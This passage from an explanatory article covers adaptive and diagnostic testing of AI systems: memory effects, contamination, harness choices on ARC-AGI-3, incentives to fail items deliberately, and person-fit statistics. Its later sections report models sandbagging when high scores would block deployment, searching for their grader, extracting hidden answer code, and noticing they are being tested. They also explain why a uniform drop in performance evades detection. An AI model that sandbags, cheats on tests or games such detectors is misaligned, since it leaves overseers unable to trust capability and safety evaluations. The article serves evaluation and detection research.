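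The table gives success rates when GPT-5.4 plays both roles, without extra training. Each rate is an average over three or four runs with different task orders.

| Tasks | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 62.6% | 83.3% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| Telecom customer service | 50.2% | 72.6% |
| Retail customer service | 79.8% | 84.0% |
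| Airline customer service | 65.0% | 63.5% |

The differences for retail and airline tasks are no larger than the variation between runs. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent with memory will improve, and can't apply one correction to all tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from the briefing itself, which could help even if it contained no past experience. GPT-5.4's success on the household tasks rose from 62.6% without a curator to 86.7% with a small curator that Zhou and colleagues had trained on practice tasks. When they made the search return nothing, success fell by at most 14.8 points, to no lower than 71.9%. So at least nine of the 24 points gained didn't depend on memories from the test.

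Learning may also be faster at the start, rather than steady as in the 40-item example. On the shopping tasks, the agent did about as well starting with 100 stored attempts as with an empty memory (44.1% compared with 45.4%). If the agent had kept improving throughout the 500 tasks, a head start should have helped, unless the stored attempts were less useful than its own.

Clearing the memory after every item is a simple way to keep ability fixed, but if people use the system with memory on, the test doesn't measure the system they use. Another option is to let the agent learn first and then freeze its memory. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, use half of their tasks to fill an agent's memory and the other half to test the agent. In static mode, the memory stays unchanged during the test, so the agent is the same for every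 task. In dynamic mode, the agent keeps updating its memory, which shows how well it adapts to a new set of tasks.

Zhou and colleagues use a third arrangement, mainly to save time. They update the agent's memory only after each batch of tasks. The memory stays the same within a batch, so a tester could estimate the agent's ability once per batch and plot how it changes. The tester could also use an adaptive test, as long as the memory changed only between batches.

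### Does the order of the tasks matter?

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks. After each task, the agent stores the task, its answer and feedback on whether it succeeded. ExpRAG, the simplest of the paper's own memory methods that search for relevant experience, adds the four most similar past experiences to the prompt by default. A more elaborate method from the paper, ReMem, also lets the agent reason about its memories and discard unhelpful ones.

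With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on household tasks, ReAct, a standard agent design that doesn't store experience from earlier tasks, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 74% for ExpRAG and 92% for ReMem. The gains were much smaller on datasets made up mostly of exam questions and mathematics problems, where ReAct averaged 0.54, ExpRAG 0.59 and ReMem 0.58. The assumption that ability stays fixed therefore seems safer for separate questions than for tasks in which an agent acts in an environment.

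ReMem's gains were larger on datasets whose tasks resembled one another. The correlation between similarity and gain was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude, although each figure is based on only about ten datasets. An agent with memory can learn a question template, which is another reason to use only one question from each.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving agents the same tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy. The table gives the success rates.

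| Memory method | Tasks | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRAG | Household | 77% | 87% |
| ExpRAG | Science experiments | 37% | 51% |
| ReMem | Household | 91% | 94% |
| ReMem | Science experiments | 63% | 68% |

ExpRAG's average success was 12 points higher when the hard tasks came first. Wei and colleagues suggest that the agent learns more that it can reuse from succeeding at hard tasks. With 134 household tasks and 90 science tasks, a 12-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but ReMem's four-point difference could easily be due to chance. An adaptive test that gives strong agents harder items and weak agents easier ones may therefore also give them different opportunities to learn, which makes their results less comparable.

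Whether the agent's memory includes failed attempts can matter even more. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts along with successful ones. ExpRAG with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 25% of household tasks, compared with 59% in the main experiment. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded on 76%, compared with 74% in the main experiment. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle failed examples better.

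An agent can still learn when its results are hidden from it. In *Just-in-Time Memory*, the system stores only the attempts that the agent's own model judges successful. The household agent improved greatly without receiving the official result.

### Learning from material supplied by the tester

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presents MemoryAgentBench, which separates teaching from testing. In one part, the agent reads about 103,000 tokens of labelled examples in chunks, with an instruction to memorise them. These might show, for instance, which of 77 categories a bank customer's question belongs to. The agent then has to classify new sentences.

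GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on average over five such datasets when it could reread the examples in its context window, the text that a model can see at once. It scored 75.4% with a keyword search that retrieved ten chunks of examples, and 32.4% with Mem0, a memory product that stores extracted information. The language model was the same each time, so a low score for a whole agent may reflect its memory software. A skill profile should specify that software as well as the prompt format.

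These scores measure how well the agents perform after the teaching, not how much they learned from it. Random guessing would average only about 4% on the five datasets, but a model that understands the category names could do far better without any examples. To measure how much an agent learned, the tester also needs the same agent's score with an empty memory.

### Questions that enter the training data

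A model can learn between tests if its developer trains it on the questions, on published answers or on discussions of them. Testers call this contamination. Clearing the agent's memory doesn't remove what the model learned, because that is now in its weights.

Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to leaks because they keep reusing their most informative items. Suppose 50 items from a bank of 1,000 have leaked. A test of 20 randomly chosen items contains one leaked item on average. But an adaptive test may choose most of its items from the 100 most informative ones. If all 50 leaked items are among those 100, which is likely when heavy use caused the leak, the test contains about ten of them. A model that has memorised those ten and passes half of the others gets 15 of 20 right instead of ten. If the items are matched to the model's ability and have a discrimination of 1.5, this raises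 its estimated ability by about 0.7.

An exposure limit caps the share of tests in which an item may appear. With 20 items per test and a cap of 10%, the bank needs at least 200 usable items. To stay under the cap, the tester has to use less informative questions. If the average discrimination falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the test needs about 31 items to match the precision of the original 20. Diagnostic tests are more constrained because they need items for every skill. If a skill has only six single-skill items and each test uses three, each of the six appears in half of all tests on average.

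Exposure limits come from human testing, where a question spreads gradually among examinees. With AI models, a single exposure may be enough to compromise a question. A company that runs its own model receives every question a tester sends to it, and one published answer key can enter the training data of many later models. Exposure limits can slow the loss of usable questions, but they work best alongside agreements that forbid the company from keeping them.

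New items avoid the problem until someone uses them. A tester can include a few unscored new items in each test and use the answers to estimate their difficulty before they replace old items. For skills such as arithmetic, a program can generate questions with new numbers for each test.

Parallel forms are tests that cover the same skills with items of similar difficulty and discrimination. The tester publishes one form and keeps the other private. If a new model does much better on the public form, while models trained before that form was published do equally well on both, contamination is a likely explanation. But with 100 items per form and a pass rate near 70%, the difference between the forms has a standard error of 6.5 points, so testing one model would reveal only a large effect.

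### Training for a type of test

Developers can also train a model for a type of test without using the test's actual questions. This may have happened with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, attributes the higher score to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public.

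Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre.

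This is weaker evidence than a comparison of parallel forms would be, because Witness and ARC-AGI-3 contain different games and may need different skills. It also doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the actual test games. Practice on similar games could give a model real skill at them while making the benchmark a poorer measure of how it handles something unfamiliar.

Knowledge of a particular game can inflate a score much more. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness (the software around a model). The model scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy came from the people who built the harness rather than from the model's training, but a tester who saw only the first result would make the same mistake.

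### ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and use what it has learned on later levels. Clearing the agent's memory after every action would prevent the learning that the benchmark measures.

The score depends on how much experience the agent needs. For each completed level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs ten actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 0.25. Thinking without acting doesn't count, and later levels have more weight. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

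According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both records at the time. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has written, so some memory remains. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The table compares the two harnesses at four of the model's reasoning-effort settings.

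| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting makes little difference with the adapter, but the result ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. A low score with the standard harness may therefore mean that the model could have learned the game but failed to keep what it had worked out.

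OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this happens with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. After OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

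OpenAI benefits from better scores for its model, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar gap, which supports the explanation.

The choice of harness depends on the purpose of the test. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to how customers use Astra. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all users of a company's model, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard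 harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize found that once the strongest models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected AI systems to need much more exploration. This kind of learning looks more like suddenly acquiring a skill than gaining 0.05 per item. A score near 100% also leaves no room to measure faster learning, because the formula gives no credit for beating the human figure.

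### Test, teach and retest

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games so that players start with little relevant knowledge. For an ordinary skill, such as arithmetic, a tester has to measure the starting level. The usual design is to test the skill, teach it, and test it again with a parallel form of the first test. Educational psychologists call this dynamic assessment.

An agent may improve between the two tests because it learned from the first test rather than from the lessons. The tester can check this with a second copy of the agent that gets unrelated lessons of the same length. Suppose both copies pass 20% of the arithmetic items at first. After the lessons, the first copy passes 80% and the second passes 30%. Practice and extra text then account for about ten points of the first copy's improvement, and the arithmetic lessons account for the other 50. The copies start out identical, unlike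 two groups of students. The tester should give half of the copies the two test forms in the opposite order, in case one form is slightly easier, and should freeze every copy's memory during the second test.

The lessons may also reveal a skill that the model already had. If it knew arithmetic but misunderstood the answer format, worked examples could fix that without teaching it any arithmetic. A tester can check for this by showing a control copy of the model the same format with unrelated content. To measure learning in general, a tester can use an invented rule that no model could know in advance, such as a new symbol for a sequence of operations.

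An ordinary skill profile leaves out the learning rate, which is the gain in ability per lesson, example or action. Two models may both be unable to do arithmetic, but after five worked examples one might answer 80% of new items correctly and the other 25%. A developer can probably fix the first model's weakness with better prompts or a memory of solved problems, while the second may need further training. The rate can also differ between skills, so a model that learns arithmetic quickly may learn chart reading slowly.

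The gain should be expressed on the ability scale, because the same gain in ability changes the pass rate by different amounts depending on the starting pass rate. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a gain of one unit raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but one of 88% only to 95%.

Measuring a gain in ability takes many more questions than measuring ability once, because errors in both tests affect the result. If each test has 20 well-matched questions with a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.3 for each ability estimate and about 0.42 for the gain. A gain of half a unit would then be hard to tell from no gain. Reducing the gain's standard error to 0.2 takes about 90 questions in each test, or 180 in total for a single skill.

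## Can a test give the system a reason to answer wrongly or to cheat?

The statistical models described so far assume that a test-taker does its best on every item. Economists who study tests instead ask how a test-taker would answer if it cared only about the result. Their test-takers are usually students or job candidates, but an AI model can "care" about a result in this sense if its training has rewarded behaviour that leads to it.

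### When it pays to fail an item

Suppose an adaptive test has two items. A right answer to the first leads to a hard item that the model passes 40% of the time, and a wrong answer leads to an easy item that it passes 90% of the time. If only the second answer counts, the model does best by failing the first item on purpose, which gives it a 90% chance of success. If it tried its best and passed the first item half the time, its chance would be 65%.

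The tester can remove this incentive by making the hard item worth more than 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as much as the easy one. Scoring with θ accounts for difficulty automatically and also counts the first answer. The table shows the estimated ability for each set of answers if the first item has a difficulty of 0, the model's true ability is 0 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5.

| First answer | Second item | Second answer | Estimated ability |
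|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Hard | Right | 0.88 |
| Right | Hard | Wrong | 0.06 |
| Wrong | Easy | Right | −0.31 |
| Wrong | Easy | Wrong | −1.17 |

Even the lowest estimate after a right first answer is higher than the highest estimate after a wrong one, so a model can't raise its estimate by deliberately getting the first question wrong.

Scoring by difficulty doesn't help if a model has a reason to score low, for example because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would delay its release. Extra credit for hard items gives such a model more reason to get them wrong. Suppose the developer restricts any model with an estimate above −0.2. One deliberate mistake on the first item is enough to avoid the restriction, whatever the model answers next.

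### When full effort is always best

Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, analyse tests that end in a pass or a fail. The test-taker knows its own ability, which sets its chance p of passing each item with full effort. For each item, it chooses an effort a between 0 and 1 and passes with probability a × p. The tester sees only the results. Making an effort has no downside in itself, so the only reason to hold back is to influence the rest of the test.

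The tester announces in advance which item will follow each series of results, and which series will earn a pass. Test-takers are either "good" types, who should pass, or "bad" types, who should fail. The tester gains one point for passing a good type, loses one for passing a bad type and gets nothing for failing either.

Deb and Stewart prove that full effort is best for every type under two conditions:

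- No bad type is more likely than a good type to pass any item. They call this group monotonicity.
- One kind of item is more informative than all the others. Passing it is stronger evidence of a good type than passing any other item, and failing it is stronger evidence of a bad type.

The tester should then use that kind of item throughout and pass everyone who gets more than a set number right. Answering an item wrongly on purpose cannot make the rest of the test easier, because the next item is equally hard either way.

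An ordinary adaptive test doesn't meet the second condition, because no single item difficulty gives the strongest evidence both when the system passes and when it fails. Under the two-parameter model with equal discriminations, passing is stronger evidence of high ability when the item is hard, and failing is stronger evidence of low ability when the item is easy.

Deb and Stewart give an example in which the second condition fails and the test-taker benefits from holding back. The tester chooses three questions, each of type X or Y.

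| Type | Should pass the test? | Share of test-takers | Chance of passing X | Chance of passing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Middling | Yes | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Weak | No | 40% | 10% | 1% |

If everyone tried their best, the tester should start with X. Anyone who fails it gets two tries at Y and must get at least one right to pass the test. Anyone who passes it gets X again, then a third X if that answer is right or Y if it is wrong, and must get the last answer right. The middling type's chance of passing the test is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 16% after passing the first item and 1 − 0.85² = 28% after failing it. It should therefore fail the first item on purpose, because a right answer makes the tester treat it as strong. Here the tester benefits, since the middling type deserves to pass.

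Group monotonicity is also doubtful for AI systems, which often fail items that weaker systems pass. In another of Deb and Stewart's examples, the good types pass an item 38% of the time on average and the bad type passes it 40%. If everyone tried, the tester should favour those who fail. But test-takers who know this all fail on purpose, so the tester learns nothing from the item. The tester does better with an item that is less informative by the usual statistical standard but which good types pass slightly more often than the bad type.

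The theorem also assumes that every test-taker wants to pass. In this model, a capable test-taker can imitate a weak one by reducing its effort, but not the reverse. Apart from guessing and cheating, a right answer is therefore still good evidence of ability, but a wrong answer is good evidence of inability only if the test-taker had a reason to try.

### Memorised answers and faked results

Choosing questions at random makes it harder to prepare for a test by memorising answers. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) models a tester who draws questions from a known pool and a test-taker who can memorise only some of the answers. Suppose the pool has 100 equally valuable questions, the test has ten and the test-taker can memorise 20. It will have memorised all ten if the test never changes, but only two on average if the tester draws them at random.

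It is sometimes better to give questions unequal chances of appearing. In this model, the benefit of memorising an answer is the question's value in points times the chance that it appears. Test-takers gain most from memorising questions that are both valuable and common, so the tester should ask these less often than their value alone would suggest. The tester can reveal the probabilities as long as the actual draw stays secret. But this protects the test only if test-takers can memorise a limited number of answers, so drawing different questions won't help if an AI system's training data included the whole item bank.

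Keeping the procedure secret can also help, depending on whether test-takers fake their results or actually improve. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) consider a candidate who must pass two tests and can change its attributes before each one, which takes effort. If the order is fixed, the candidate can prepare for one test and then readjust for the other. A random order that the tester keeps secret may force the candidate to prepare for both at once.

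If preparation brings real improvement, as the tester wants, a secret random order selects only qualified candidates under mild conditions, even when the pass marks are no stricter than the true requirements. If preparation is only faking, the pass marks must be stricter than the true requirements to keep out unqualified candidates. Stricter marks also exclude some qualified candidates, so Qiu and Shan find that the tester should make the procedure easier by using a fixed order.

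Something similar could happen if a developer tuned one prompt for an arithmetic test and another for a chart-reading test. Requiring the same prompt for both tests would show whether one system can do both tasks. But Qiu and Shan assume that larger changes take more effort, so their results don't cover a model that can fake any test result without effort.

Higher stakes can make a test less informative. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model an employer who watches a worker on probation. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost c per unit of time. Watching reveals the worker's type only if imitation doesn't pay, which in their set-up requires

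λ_G(H − V) + λ_B(V − F) ≤ c

Here λ_G is the rate at which good work produces a pass, and λ_B is the rate at which poor work produces a fail. H, F and V are the values the bad worker places on being hired, being fired and staying on probation. With H = 1, F = −1, V = 0 and c = 0.5, the two rates can add up to at most 0.5. If the stakes double to H = 2 and F = −2, the limit falls to 0.25. Observation closer than the limit allows would give the bad worker a reason to behave well until the probation ended. An AI model with harmful tendencies may have a similar incentive in a safety test that determines whether its developer releases it.

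### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

These theories apply to an AI model only if it responds to being tested. Researchers have studied at least four such responses, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another. The table illustrates them with an arithmetic test.

| Behaviour | Example | A comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises that the questions are a test | Can it tell test questions from those of real users? |
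| Sandbagging | It works out the right answer but gives a wrong one, because a high score would delay its release | Its score when high scores have bad consequences and when low scores do |
| Cheating | It copies the answers from a file it wasn't supposed to open | Its score with and without access to the file |
| Obedience | It gives wrong answers because the prompt tells it to | Its score with and without the instruction |

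A model can do its best even when it knows it is being tested, and it can cheat without recognising that it is in a test. If a model answers wrongly when instructed to, this shows that it can fail on purpose, but not that it would choose to.

### Do models recognise tests?

Recent models can often recognise a test when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models the newest did best. The models' judgements depended partly on which model had written the transcript. All the judges tested for this effect rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with other models, so a careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking.

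This experiment measures a capability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a conversation is a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering.

One alternative is to read the model's reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activations of six open-weight models with what the models wrote. A simple probe at each model's best layer distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote was below 0.19.

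That correlation is hard to interpret because almost all the written answers scored zero. The probe may also have picked up other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Still, when a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test.

How often models mention being tested also changes during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the rate in one open model was about 1% in pretraining and rose with fine-tuning on example answers. It then fell sharply with training on preferences and rose again with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The example answers contained remarks about being tested, which probably explains the first rise. Heidari and colleagues also found a rise after fine-tuning in the largest OLMo 3 model, from 0.9% to 3.4%, but the rate did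 not fall after preference training (3.8%). The two studies used different prompts, so the trend may depend on the test.

### Do they change their answers?

The best-known rise in evaluation awareness happened during the training of OpenAI's o3. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The rate of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of an experimental training run.

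OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that this rise occurred on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, while the same measure stayed at zero on capability tests. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment training. The result on capability tests is somewhat reassuring for diagnostic testing, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test.

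In the same study, the researchers tested directly for sandbagging by telling the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In a control version, they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment. Over the course of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version where a high score would block deployment. The final o3 acted against its developers' intentions in 10.8% of the samples from that version, up from 1.7% before the later stages of training.

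The model knew the consequences but had no instruction to do badly, so this is evidence of sandbagging rather than obedience. The researchers had told the model it was being tested, so the result isn't evidence that it can recognise a test. The scenario also made the consequences much plainer than an ordinary arithmetic test would.

Other experiments changed the model's reasoning. According to Hobbhahn, deleting remarks about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such remarks made it less common. Awareness of being tested therefore affected behaviour, at least in those alignment tests, but this doesn't show that it lowers scores on capability tests.

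Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, found that none of 13 open-weight models reliably hid misaligned behaviour from testers without special instructions or training. Researchers can also induce underperformance. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, found that plainly stating the stakes usually had little effect on scores, but stronger pressure could have a large effect.

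### When a model cheats

A model may look for ways to get a high score without solving the task. Hobbhahn reports that the model from the experimental training run regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward, rather than direct instructions, as its capabilities training continued. More reasoning may also make cheating somewhat more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between reasoning effort and how often models exploited flaws in a task, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

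Cheating can make a capability estimate almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the scoring.

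| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing answers | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models.

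Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester had closed the loopholes, the model might have solved any number of the four tasks properly, so its rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Leaving out the four tasks gives 50%, which is a fair estimate only if the model would have solved those tasks about as often as the others. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving out tasks also discards evidence. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around its 71-hour estimate is so wide.

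Cheating causes even more trouble in a short diagnostic test, because a single item can change the result. Suppose the test has three arithmetic items, and the model solves one, fails one and cheats on one. If two right answers are enough to credit the model with the skill, the result depends on whether the tester counts the cheated item as right. The tester should record the cheating separately, close the loophole and give the model a new arithmetic item. These results show GPT-5.6 Sol cheating to raise its score. They are not evidence that it would sandbag, which means deliberately scoring lower to hide an ability.

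## Can the answers show that a model is holding back?

To lower its score on purpose, a model has to fail items it could have passed, and its choice of items may reveal that it is holding back. A test-taker doing its best would rarely miss easy questions while solving hard ones. Testers of people have long used such patterns to look for fraud and careless answering. A tester can also compare the model's answers with its earlier results, or look at which answer options it picks.

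### Measuring how improbable a pattern is

One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a formula for it that amounts to

l_z = Σ (X − P)w / √(Σ w²P(1 − P)), where w = log(P / (1 − P))

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance that a test-taker with the estimated ability passes the item. The weight w is positive for items the test-taker should pass and negative for items it should fail. Unexpected answers therefore lower l_z, and a large negative value means the pattern of answers is improbable.

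Suppose a model has chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of passing five items. The table shows what each answer adds to the formula's numerator.

| Chance of passing | Weight | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.15 | −2.80 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | +0.25 | −0.59 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −1.11 | +0.28 |

The denominator is 1.16 for any pattern of answers. If the model passes the three easiest items and fails the other two, the sum is 1.06 and l_z is about +0.9. This pattern has a 29% chance of occurring. If the model passes only the three hardest items, the sum is about −5.9 and l_z is about −5.1. The chance of this pattern is about one in 3,600. Both patterns have three right answers, so they give the same estimated ability if the items discriminate equally.

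The tester then needs a cutoff. If the true ability were known, l_z would roughly follow a standard normal distribution on a long test, and 5% of test-takers doing their best would fall below −1.64. In practice the tester has to estimate ability from the same answers. As Sinharay explains, l_z then varies less than the normal distribution implies, so a cutoff from the normal table catches too few unusual patterns. The correction, which Tom Snijders proposed in 2001 and Sinharay simplifies, subtracts

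(Σ P′w)² / I

from the sum under the square root. P′ is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability, and I is the total Fisher information of the test.

The correction is small for the five items above, lowering the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.98, but it is large when nearly all the items are easy. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of passing each of ten items, 0.9 for each of another twenty, 0.8 for ten more and 0.7 for the last ten, with equal discriminations. The standard deviation of the uncorrected l_z is then only about 0.4, because each failure also lowers the estimated ability, which makes the failures look less surprising. Almost no test-taker doing its best would fall below −1.64, but a model that was holding back could easily stay above it as well.

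### An audit of 171 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their cutoff using real models instead of the normal table. In an audit published in August 2026, they calculated l_z for 171 ordinary language models on 196 items from HarmBench, the set of harmful requests. They chose the value that 10% of these models fell below, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%. This cutoff was −0.87, compared with −1.28 from the normal table.

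They then used a system prompt to tell the model that this was an evaluation and that it should act with maximum caution. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They ran the person-fit check without the same model's normal answers.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs that person-fit caught | Typical change in estimated ability |
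|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 |

Ability rose because HarmBench rewards refusals, and the models were making themselves look safer rather than less capable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this sandbagging, but the result doesn't directly measure how well the method detects hidden capability. The models also behaved this way because they were obeying an instruction.

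The numbers of runs are small. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 75% to 97% for the first row and about 21% to 53% for the last. The result for uniform caution also depended on the prompt's wording. Person-fit detected four of the 21 runs in which the prompt gave a plain instruction or a persona, but seven of the ten in which it described an incentive.

### Why a uniform change is hard to see

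Person-fit compares a model's answers with what its estimated ability predicts. If a model holds back evenly, its estimated ability falls too, so its answers still fit the estimate. For example, a model two units more able than the one in the five-item example would pass those items with chances of about 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.83 and 0.65, if each item has a discrimination of 1. If it fails the two hardest on purpose, it gets the same l_z as before, about +0.9, and looks like an ordinary, weaker model.

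Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate can reveal the change. In the audit, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged a run if the estimate had moved by more than the smallest change a 40-item test can reliably detect. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain-instruction or persona run that person-fit had missed. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each of the three kinds of change, counting a run as detected if it failed either check.

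The ability check is much less useful for detecting selective changes. With 40 well-matched items and a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.21. Even if the earlier estimate is exact, a change has to exceed about 0.4 to stand out at the 95% level, and the selective changes were typically smaller than that. Using both checks also raises the false-alarm rate above the 10% for person-fit alone, because either check can flag a model that is doing its best.

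A shift in ability shows that behaviour has changed, but not why. The company that runs a model may have updated it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it had given two months earlier, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. New training, a different prompt or a different scoring method could also move the estimate. A new model has no earlier estimate unless its developer tested it at an earlier stage. If the model was already holding back at that stage, the comparison would show no change.

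### The conflict with short tests

A short adaptive test gives especially little evidence about person-fit. It tends to select items that the model has about a 50% chance of passing, and an item with P = 0.5 has zero weight in l_z. If every item had a P of exactly 0.5, all answer patterns would be equally probable and l_z would be zero divided by zero.

Items with a pass chance close to 0.5 hardly help show whether a model is holding back. If each of 20 items has a pass chance of either 0.45 or 0.55, the most probable pattern of answers is only about 55 times as likely as the least probable one. With just two items that each have a pass chance of 0.95, passing both is 361 times as likely as failing both.

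Setting a cutoff is also a problem, because the usual distributions of person-fit statistics don't apply to adaptive tests, according to *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT* (Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop, 2006). The problem may be smaller when items have graded scores. In simulations for *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000), a version of l_z for graded scores stayed close to the normal distribution even in adaptive tests.

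Another approach is to look for runs of unexpected answers. Van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer describe a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the differences between actual and expected results as the test goes on. After item k, the sum for unexpected successes is

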